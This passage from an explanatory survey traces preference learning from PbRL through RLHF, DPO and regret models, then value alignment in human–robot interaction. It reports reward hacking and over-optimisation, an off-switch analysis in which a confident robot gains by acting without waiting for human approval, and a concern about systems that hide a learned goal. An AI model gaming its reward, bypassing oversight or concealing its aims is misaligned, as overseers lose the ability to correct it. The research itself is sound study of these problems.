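Wirth and colleagues listed learning from comparisons in bandit problems as a neighbouring subject because it did not involve sequences, but it became the field's main application with language models.

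However, a conversation is a sequence of replies. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix an essay without saying what is wrong with it. A guess might score 6 and end the conversation. A question about what the user wants might score only 3 but lead to a reply that scores 9. A system that considers only the immediate score will guess. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the methods behind ChatGPT and similar systems effectively set the discount factor γ to 0, without explanation, so that later rewards count for nothing. The preference comparisons can't show whether 0 is right, because each one covers a single action.

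### Buying comparisons in bulk

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes how AI companies buy human judgements. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons each week. Buyers expect to throw away more data from the early batches, while they and the supplier are still working out the instructions.

Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes. They work best when the replies come from the model in training or a close relative, since replies differ between model families. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. The problem has partly shifted from picking the most informative pair to managing annotators' work, which includes deciding when to collect comparisons, which version of the model to use, and what instructions to give.

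When there are many raters, a split in their answers can come from disagreement between them as well as from each rater's inconsistency. Wirth and colleagues usually had one expert in mind, who might make mistakes or be unable to rank a fast run against a safe one. If a group of raters picks reply A over reply B 73% of the time, each of them may be choosing A 73% of the time, or 73% of them may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same gap of about 1 between the replies' scores in both cases. More answers would average out the inconsistency in the first case but would not settle the disagreement in the second. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss raters with different preferences as a separate problem, and Lambert lists whether disagreement is "noise or signal" among the open questions in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. How to combine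 conflicting preferences is an older question from social choice theory.

### Over-optimising the learned reward

Wirth and colleagues gave reward hacking as one reason to learn from preferences. An engineer who rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for removing all visible dirt may get a robot that covers the dirt up. A person comparing two runs could reject that behaviour without having foreseen it.

A reward model learned from preferences can fail in the same way, because it only approximates what raters prefer. Suppose raters tended to prefer the fuller of two replies, and the reward model has learned to add 0.01 points per word. Among replies of 100 to 200 words, length changes the score by at most 1 point, and the model may still predict the raters' choices well. But a policy that learns to write 1,000 words scores 8 points more for length than a 200-word reply would, without being any more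 helpful. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Optimising the policy more strongly for the score moves its replies further from those on which the score was accurate.

Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which limits the damage. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another remedy, maximising the reward only up to a threshold, but neither method corrects the reward model.

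Over-optimisation is also harder to detect in language than in games. Christiano's team could check an Atari agent against the game's score, but there is no equivalent score for a poem. Developers often measure how accurately a reward model predicts people's choices. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy", because developers want a good policy, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce one.

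### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to replace the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it with a single round of ordinary supervised training. Their method, DPO, has the same aim as the usual procedure, a high reward minus Ziegler's penalty for drifting, and β again sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function r, there is a formula for the policy that does this best:

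π\*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply and π_ref is the original model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the original model with high-reward replies made more likely and low-reward replies less likely. The formula is hard to use directly, because calculating Z(x) means adding up over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

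r(x, y) = β × log[ π\*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ] + β × log Z(x)

Both replies answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms are equal and cancel when the Bradley–Terry model takes the gap between the two rewards. This leaves a prediction of the rater's choice that depends only on the policy and the original model, and training can adjust the policy to make the predictions fit. For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the loss to minimise is

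loss = −log σ( β × log[ π(y₁ given x) / π_ref(y₁ given x) ] − β × log[ π(y₂ given x) / π_ref(y₂ given x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap in reward into a probability.

Before training, the policy and the original model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected reply's probability stays the same. To raise the predicted chance to 73% and lower the loss to 0.31, the policy has to make the preferred reply about 22,000 times as likely as before. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a 200-token reply each token has to become only about 5% more likely.

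Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or outperformed the usual procedure at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising, and answering single prompts, and was much simpler to run. Two years later, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviewed the follow-up work.

DPO removes the separate reward model, but the policy still implies a reward equal to β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made each reply. If raters favoured long replies, the policy will learn to favour them too. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation affects DPO.

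### Older ways of learning a policy directly

Learning a policy directly from preferences was already an aim of PbRL. Wirth and colleagues stated the general goal in a form close to DPO's: find a policy that makes the preferred run more probable than the rejected one, by as wide a margin as possible. The methods used at the time were very different from DPO's.

In 2012 Aaron Wilson and colleagues used the expert's answers to estimate how plausible each candidate policy was, counting a policy as more plausible if its runs resembled the ones the expert had preferred. This required a measure of similarity between runs, which is hard to define for many tasks. In 2013 and 2014 Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided needing one by keeping a pool of policies, asking for comparisons between their runs and generating new policies from the best ones. But they could not reuse old answers for new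 policies, so they needed many answers. Direct searches like these typically suited policies with fewer than a hundred parameters.

DPO works with billions of parameters and can learn repeatedly from one fixed set of comparisons, partly because of its mathematics and partly because it addresses a bandit problem. A language model can calculate the probability of a reply exactly, because that probability depends only on the model. The probability of a robot's run depends on physics that the software usually doesn't know. DPO used a new method to pursue the old aim of learning a policy directly. Kaufmann and colleagues write that hardly anyone had practised direct policy learning for a long time before language models revived it.

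### More reward or fewer mistakes?

DPO and the standard RLHF methods both assume that people tend to prefer whichever behaviour collects more reward. Researchers call the reward collected within a clip of a longer task its *partial return*. W. Bradley Knox, who had helped to create TAMER, doubted that people judge clips this way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible.

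Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charging dock. Two clips each show it starting five steps from the dock and taking two steps, towards the dock in one clip and away from it in the other.

| | Towards the dock | Away from the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the end | −3 | −7 |
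| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If the robot's moves have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

The second path has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each path half the time. With negative regret in place of reward, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose the first path 98% of the time.

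The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another of Knox's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't lost any points. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

Partial return has a further problem, which more data can't fix. If the robot's reward changes from −1 to +1 per step, clips of the same length all gain the same amount, so the model's predictions don't change. But the best policy is now to stay away from the dock forever to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons generated by regret always contain enough information to recover the right behaviour, whereas comparisons generated by partial return sometimes don't.

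The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision and that they judge the decision rather than the luck that followed. Someone who prefers a clip because the lottery ticket in it wins doesn't fit the model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

### The delivery experiment

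To find out which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk to judge the driving of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 point and roadblocks took away 1. The researchers presented the points as dollars and had participants drive the van themselves before judging it.

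Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on questions about the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each model's fit by its average loss on answers it had not been fitted to. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fitted better than partial return, but it left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

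The choice between the regret and partial return models mattered most when there was little data. With about 90 preferences or fewer, reward functions learned through regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned through partial return. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help partial return, and without that part, partial return did worse than driving at random.

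The experiment is good evidence that people consider where a path is heading as well as what has happened on it. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the participants knew the exact value of every event, while someone rating a reply has no such values to go on.

### Why the usual method works anyway

If people judge by regret, RLHF should have done worse than it has, because it assumes they judge by reward. Knox and colleagues explained in 2023 why this mismatch may not matter much. An algorithm designed for preferences based on reward, but trained on preferences based on regret, learns the advantage of each action compared with the best one available. In the dock example, a step towards the dock has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. A robot trained with these numbers as rewards will still go to the dock, and it will learn faster because it gets useful feedback at every step.

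If errors in the learned advantages make the steps around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the robot can collect endless reward by repeating that loop. If they make every loop add up to less than 0, the robot will try to finish the task even when it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating advantage as reward changed performance in 75, and this explanation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those.

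The same reasoning suggests an answer to the essay problem. If a rater scores the chatbot's question highly because it will lead to a better edit, the score already accounts for that later benefit. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then the right policy, and the discount factor doesn't matter. Developers would have to change how they interpret the score, but not their code. However, raters would have to foresee how a conversation will go. Wirth and colleagues had noticed the same trade-off in robotics, where preferences between single actions are easy for software to use but require the expert to know the long-term outcome.

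The regret model also led to a direct method for tasks with many steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, brought together authors of the DPO and regret papers. They used a standard form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the advantage of an action is a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. Each clip therefore has a score that depends only on the policy:

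score of a clip = sum over its steps of γᵗ × α × log π(action given state)

Here t is the step number. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a person's choice from two such scores, and training adjusts the policy until the predictions fit people's choices. If α and γ are both 1, and a policy steps towards the dock with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1, the two paths score −0.2 and −4.6. The policy therefore implies a 99% chance that a person prefers the first path.

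Hejna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images this way. Their method matched earlier ones based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast, and with more comparisons per clip it beat them on five of six tasks. Their work applied a technique closely related to DPO to the long robot tasks that PbRL started with. Later papers, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), have built on it.

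Partial return is still the more common model, partly because it is simpler to learn from. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch between people and models by studying how to get people to answer the way a given model assumes.

### Preferences beside checkable rewards

By 2026, preferences were one of several sources of reward for language models. When a task has a right answer, a program can often check the model's answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. The check then supplies the reward, without a rater or reward model. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

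Developers also turn checks into preferences, for example by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and marking the correct one as preferred. For formatting instructions, they can ask a model to describe the ocean in lower-case letters, ask again without the lower-case instruction, and prefer the reply that follows it. Lambert reports that in narrow areas such pairs can work better than pairs chosen for general quality.

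AI models now supply some of the judgements used to train the leading models, and according to Lambert, it isn't known how much those models still depend on human raters. Lambert also knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a finished model shows the behaviour that raters were instructed to favour.

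## How did value alignment enter human–robot interaction?

The phrase "value alignment" reached robotics largely through one group at the University of California, Berkeley. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student in robotics there when an adviser returned from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk from AI. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made the subject a central research focus. In a Future of Life Institute podcast from around 2018, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell called badly specified objectives partly "a bug in the theory", because researchers had taken the reward function as given and so hadn't asked how to arrive at the right one.

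In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Two of the paper's authors, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, had helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A third, Anca Dragan, ran a new laboratory for human–robot interaction (HRI) at Berkeley.

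### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- the states the world can be in, and the probabilities of moving from one to another
- the actions open to the human and the actions open to the robot
- a parameter θ, which determines what the human wants and which only the human can see
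- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and that is the same for both players
- a starting probability for each combination of state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor for later rewards

On each turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot has to work out θ from the human's actions.

A simpler plan is to have a robot learn a person's reward function and then follow it. One of the two flaws Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to fix in this plan is that a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is always to get the human what the human wants, and learning the reward parameters θ only makes it better at this.

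The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. But someone who wants a robot to take over making the coffee would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot might also ask what a button does. In CIRL these behaviours are worthwhile because they raise the reward that the person and the robot share, so nobody has to program them separately.

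In an example from the paper, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to behave this way will infer from two staples that the person prefers staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

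Designers of robots that learn from demonstrations should therefore expect experienced users to break the software's assumptions, because doing so teaches the robot better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this kind of teaching in simulation, with a robot that learned by being steered around a grid. In one case, the efficient demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot inferred the reward much more accurately from instructive demonstrations. A program played the teacher, so the experiment measured how much good teaching could help, but not how well people teach.

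Games in which several players each know only part of the situation are usually very hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the human's knowledge of θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the game can be turned into a planning problem for a single agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. In the best solution, the robot's action depends only on the current state and its beliefs about θ. The proof assumes the human and robot agreed on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

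Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) extended a model of assistance that Alan Fern and colleagues published in 2014, in which a helper doesn't know the user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that model as a special case of CIRL. Fern's model treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the helper. CIRL made the user a player in a game with the helper.

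### Would the robot let someone switch it off?

The group then used the game to study a question from outside robotics. In its paper on corrigibility, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had doubted that uncertainty about human values would make an agent accept being switched off. In the podcast, Hadfield-Menell describes a follow-up paper, "The Off-Switch Game", which found that a robot unsure of its objective will always let a person switch it off if it believes that the person is perfectly rational, which is a strong condition.

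Suppose a robot estimates that a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it waits for the person to approve the action or switch the robot off, the expected value is 6, because a rational person will stop every bad action and no good ones. If the person decides wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by acting without waiting.

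As the robot learns more, it has less reason to wait. If it is 95% sure that the action is good and the person makes mistakes more than 5% of the time, it does better by going ahead. "Should Robots Be Obedient?", another paper from the group, found that a robot whose model leaves out some of what people care about becomes overconfident and disobeys too often. Hadfield-Menell took this as an argument for making robots more obedient than the theory recommends, since designers will almost never list everything that matters.

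For roboticists this question was an import, for the same reason as it would be for most control theorists.

### The ChefWorld kitchen

The first CIRL paper assumed a human who acts perfectly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017), an early robotics paper with "value alignment" in its title, replaced this human with one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan were co-authors, and the US Navy's and Air Force's research offices helped fund the work. Jaime Fisac, the lead author, later worked on the control theory of safety.

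Fisac and colleagues took their model of human choice from psychology and econometrics:

P(human chooses action a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(β × Q(a′))

Q(a) is the best result the team can expect if the human takes action a, given what the human wants and what the robot currently believes. β measures how rational the human is. When β is 0, the human acts at random, and as β increases, the human picks the best action more reliably. With two actions and a β of 1, this model of the human's choice is the Bradley–Terry formula.

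The robot uses the same formula in reverse. After seeing the human act, it updates its belief about each possible goal θ by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ = old belief in θ × P(human chooses a if θ is the goal), rescaled so that all the beliefs add up to 1

The two formulas depend on each other, because an action's value to the human depends partly on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on that value. Fisac and colleagues solve for both at once, working backwards from the end of the task. They call the human *pedagogic*, because the human considers what the robot will learn from each action. They call the robot *pragmatic*, a term from linguistics, because it interprets actions the way a listener interprets a remark, by considering why somebody would have chosen it.

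Suppose a robot in a kitchen thinks there is an 80% chance that the person wants salad, which needs spinach, and a 20% chance that they want soup, which must not have any. The person could chop spinach but waits. Let β be 5. If they want salad, chopping is worth 1 and waiting 0.6, because waiting might confuse the robot. If they want soup, chopping is worth 0 and waiting 0.9. A person who wants salad would wait 12% of the time and one who wants soup 99% of the time, so the robot raises its belief in soup from 20% to 67%.

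A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wants salad would wait half the time, since they could just as well let the robot chop the spinach. The probability this robot assigns to soup therefore rises only to 33%, and it keeps making salad. A similar misunderstanding occurs in the paper's own two-recipe example, where the person takes the same actions with both robots but only the pragmatic one infers that they want soup.

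The test kitchen, ChefWorld, has three ingredients: spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The team scores if it finishes the recipe that the person has in mind, and the person can't tell the robot which one that is. With four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start, the chances of success were:

| How rational the human is | Standard method | Cooperative method |
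|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5 the cooperative method succeeded about twice as often as the standard one. Even at β = 2.5 it did about as well as the standard method did with a perfect human.

Fisac and colleagues calculated these figures for a simulated human who follows exactly the formula the robot assumes, so 97% is what a robot can achieve if its model of the person is right. The comparison also changes both the robot and the human, because the human in the standard method doesn't try to teach. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that value alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", although they are a good reason to try the method on people.

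Fisac and colleagues point out another difficulty. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, two players who both take blue to mean red will also cooperate perfectly. Neither convention is mathematically better. People usually settle on the obvious one, and a robot would need to do the same.

A year later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a way to solve larger cooking games. But it conceded that the field was "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world, where states are continuous and have many dimensions.

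The noisy-choice formula may be the weakest part. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk to alignment researchers, Dragan (2023) called it "completely wrong", though useful. Dragan's group had found that even a tiny error in just the wrong part of the model of the person can make the learned reward catastrophically bad. They could guarantee that a better model of the person leads to a better reward only under an extra mathematical assumption about how people's behaviour depends on the reward. Dragan thought that real behaviour probably comes close to meeting this assumption but falls short.

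### Values as the weights of one task

By 2023, researchers who study trust in machines had also adopted the term. Shreyas Bhat of the University of Michigan and three co-authors wanted to test the earlier work's assumption that people benefit when a robot's values match theirs.

Their idea of values was much narrower than Russell's. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, define value alignment as "the degree of dynamic goal alignment within a task". Their task was a computer game in which a soldier searches a town for gunmen. At each building a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a software agent, which the papers call a robot, recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. This protects the soldier but takes time. The player makes the final decision, and the cost of each decision is

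cost = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

A single number, w, represents the player's values. The robot estimates w by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, starting with a belief about w and updating it each time the player follows or rejects a recommendation. Abbeel and Andrew Ng had solved the same kind of problem for drivers in 2004, so this part of the work applied a new name, "value alignment", to an existing problem.

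The studies also depart from the original theory. In CIRL, the only true reward is the human's, and the robot serves it without adopting it. In Bhat's studies, which have no true reward, the player and the robot each have their own weights, and an aligned robot replaces its weights with the player's.

The robot also keeps track of the player's trust, a number t between 0 and 1. It assumes that the player follows a recommendation with probability

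t + (1 − t) × q

where q is the chance that the player would have chosen that action anyway, according to the noisy-choice formula. If trust is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the player follows the recommendation 80% of the time. Trust rises when a recommendation turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, by the player's own weights, and falls when it turns out worse.

### Does an aligned robot earn more trust?

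Bhat and his co-authors compared three versions of the robot:

- The *non-learner* assumes that the player's weights are the same as its own.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimates the player's weights and uses them to predict how the player will react, but bases its recommendations on its own.
- The *adaptive learner* estimates the player's weights and adopts them.

Each participant played three missions of 40 buildings, one with each version, in an order that varied between participants. After each building, they rated their trust in the robot on a slider.

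In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) reported a first study in which 12 engineering students trusted the adaptive learner most and agreed with it most often. The paper still puts the robot's "values" in quotation marks.

Bhat and Shi (2023) then described two experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. In the first, with 30 students, the robot started with a well-informed *prior*, or initial belief, about w. The researchers had calculated it from the choices of similar students in an earlier study, and it leaned towards saving health. In the second, with 24 students, the robot started with no information about w and treated every value as equally likely.

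| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prior: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good prior: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| Good prior: intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| No prior: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No prior: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
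| No prior: intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Personal alignment helped only when the robot lacked a good prior. In that case participants trusted the adaptive learner more, found the work less frustrating and thought they were performing better, but the differences in team performance were not statistically significant in either experiment. The screen showed enough information for participants to make good decisions whatever the robot recommended.

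When the prior was good, participants trusted the three versions almost equally but were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

The adaptive learner's benefit in the second experiment depends heavily on the robot it was compared with. In the researchers' simulations, the non-adaptive robot gave health and time equal weight, and an injury and a delay carried the same penalty of 10. Sending in the armoured vehicle always causes the delay, whereas going in without it causes an injury only if there is a threat. A robot with equal weights therefore never recommends protection, even if the chance of a threat is 90%. A robot that gives health a weight of 0.7 recommends it whenever the chance is above 43%. If the non-adaptive robots in the experiment behaved like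 the simulated one, participants who cared about the soldier's health had good reason to distrust them. A sensible average weight, as used in the first experiment, seems to have earned at least as much trust as learning each participant's weights did in the second, though the two experiments had different participants.

In the simulations, a robot whose weights didn't match the player's lost little trust when threats were rare, but when threats were common, cautious players quickly stopped trusting a robot that took risks. Trust was generally very low even when the weights matched, if the player and the robot were both extremely cautious. This was because the simulated player judged each recommendation by its outcome, and counted the armoured vehicle as a waste of time if there turned out to be no gunman in the building. W. Bradley Knox's group had raised the same issue in preference learning,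 where it matters whether people judge a decision itself or the luck that followed it.

These findings rest on fewer people than the number of papers suggests. The 2024 chapter reports the same 24 participants as the second experiment. The 12 engineering students may also be among them, since Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data when they wrote the first paper. In total there were between 54 and 66 participants, all students at one university, playing one game with one weight to learn. A more varied group would probably make personal learning look better, because an average weight would suit fewer people.

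Bhat and Shi call their work one of the few studies, "if not the only", to provide empirical evidence that value alignment is beneficial. The 2024 chapter mentions another, by Manisha Natarajan and colleagues, in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it kept adapting to how they wanted it to drive. The Natarajan paper is about adaptation and preferences, so whether it counts as a study of value alignment depends on who describes it.

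### Anca Dragan's path from robot arms to Gemini

Dragan co-wrote both the CIRL paper and the ChefWorld paper, and moved to Google DeepMind around the end of 2023 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. In *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, Dragan described a career spent pursuing one question, from the motion of a robot arm during a PhD, through virtual assistants and self-driving cars, to Google's Gemini models. Most of the visible work was about how to optimise, but Dragan cared more about what to optimise, and traced this to "an intuition in grad school".

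The research supports much of this account. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, Dragan controlled a robot by moving in front of a camera, while the robot tried to infer which object she wanted it to pick up. At Berkeley in 2015 and 2016, Dorsa Sadigh, one of Dragan's students, learned reward functions by asking people which of two behaviours was better. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) calls this "RLHF before it was cool". Riad Akrour's group had been learning from such judgements since 2011, so Sadigh's work was part of an existing line of research. Dragan also spent one day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo, where the questions included how to define a comfortable ride and when a car may cross a double line.

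Dragan's earlier recollections describe a less continuous history. In the 2023 talk, Dragan said of the early years in robotics, "I didn't worry about objectives and alignment because robots just didn't work." The robot obviously had to pick up the object without hitting anything, and it failed at both. In 2024, Dragan said the work on alignment began in 2015, soon after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added to the concern because it showed how quickly machines were getting better at pursuing whatever goal they had.

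Descriptions of the Berkeley laboratory also changed. L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, a conference biography from Dragan's time as an assistant professor, describes the laboratory's subject as algorithms for human–robot interaction and doesn't use the word "alignment". Underline's *Anca Dragan*, written after Dragan's move to DeepMind, lists AI alignment among the core problems the laboratory had worked on "since the lab's inception".

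The label "value alignment" was partly applied to this work after the fact, but it has a basis in the early work. The CIRL paper appeared in 2016, and in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), Dragan already says that the key to value alignment is for machines to be uncertain about their objectives and to treat what people do and say as evidence about those objectives. Dragan adds that roboticists had left people out when they defined their problems. Their definition of how a robot should move ignored the people around it, and their methods for learning from demonstrations assumed that people demonstrate perfectly.

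The question of what to optimise remains, but the danger Dragan associates with it has changed. Around 2015 Dragan worried that a robot told to tidy a room would sweep away a house of cards, not knowing that anybody cared about it. Rohin Shah, another student, worked on inferring that somebody cared from the fact that the cards were still standing. A language model can now say that the owner probably wants to keep them. In 2024 Dragan was more worried about a system that knows what people would object to but has learned a different goal in training, and so has a reason to hide what it is doing. Robot arms that could barely pick up a cup had not raised this problem. Developers can't yet solve it by simply making the model's own judgement the goal, because that judgement may flip when somebody rewords the question.

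### Work that kept its older names

Many HRI researchers continued to work on related problems without calling them alignment. One was *intent inference*, which means working out what a person is trying to do. Another was *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot control a movement together. For example, someone steers a robot arm roughly towards a cup and the robot corrects the path. The robot needs intent inference to identify which cup the person wants, so the experiment from Dragan's doctorate belongs to this tradition.

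In 2013 Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied the reverse problem. They looked for *legible motion*, movement that lets an observer guess the robot's goal early. If two cups stand side by side, the robot might swing its arm wide to the left to show that it is reaching for the left one, even though a straight path would be shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with their own method, in which the human chooses actions that make the human's reward clear to the robot.

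These terms remain in use partly because they are more precise. A robot can infer correctly that someone wants the left cup and still reach for it so fast that it frightens them. Its intent inference has succeeded, but it hasn't learned how the person weighs speed against comfort, which "value alignment" in robotics usually covers. Some assistance doesn't require knowing the goal. *Anca Dragan*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, lists among her research interests assistants that "empower people without having to infer their intentions", and lists "value alignment or preference learning" as a single topic.

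Research on trust in robots also has a vocabulary that predates value alignment. In an experiment by Min Chen and colleagues, a robot arm clearing objects started with the easy ones so that people would trust it enough not to interrupt when it reached for the harder ones. Chen's group called this trust-aware planning. The robot managed the person's confidence in it and didn't need to learn what the person valued.

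Later authors have sometimes applied the new term to papers that did not use it in their titles. Bhat and Shi class two such papers as work on aligning values and goals: "Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions", which Sadigh wrote with Erdem Bıyık in 2018, and the 2017 paper on Atari games from which RLHF developed. Using such lists to count papers on value alignment would exaggerate how much of the work began under that name.

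### Alignment in both directions

In most of this research the robot adjusts to the person, but some HRI researchers now also study how the person adjusts to the robot. In a 2022 experiment by Luyao Yuan and colleagues, which Bhat and Shi summarise, a person who knew the true reward function supervised a group of robots that tried to learn it from the person's corrections. The person tried to work out what the robots had learned so far and chose corrections accordingly. Yuan and colleagues measured how close the robots' estimate came to the true reward and how accurately the person judged what the robots had learned. They found evidence of learning on both sides.

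CIRL already included the basic idea that a good teacher has to keep track of what the robot believes. In ChefWorld, Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person could do this and treated any mistakes as noise. Yuan's experiment tested whether real people can. If they can't, a robot that interprets every action as a deliberate hint will draw the wrong conclusions, for example when someone in the kitchen waits only because the phone rang.

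A person can also give a robot a poor goal because they are wrong about how it will carry out the instruction. Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan developed an algorithm for this case, in which the robot asks questions to find out what the person wanted.

"Two-way" can also mean that the robot shouldn't always give way. In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues point out that a player's values may not be the best ones for the task. They suggest that the robot move towards the player's weights far enough to keep the player's trust, but not adopt them completely. Bhat and Shi give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance how much pain a patient will tolerate today against the patient's long-term health. If the robot learned its weights only from which exercises the patient skips, it would soon stop suggesting the painful ones.

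## What does alignment mean for robots built on large pretrained models?

The robots in the Berkeley papers on value alignment had to learn only a few weights. Since 2023, many roboticists have instead started from large neural networks pretrained on text and images from the web. They have also borrowed the vocabulary of language-model training, including the word "alignment", which now has several technical meanings in robotics. Most of these meanings are unrelated to what people want.

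### Movements as text

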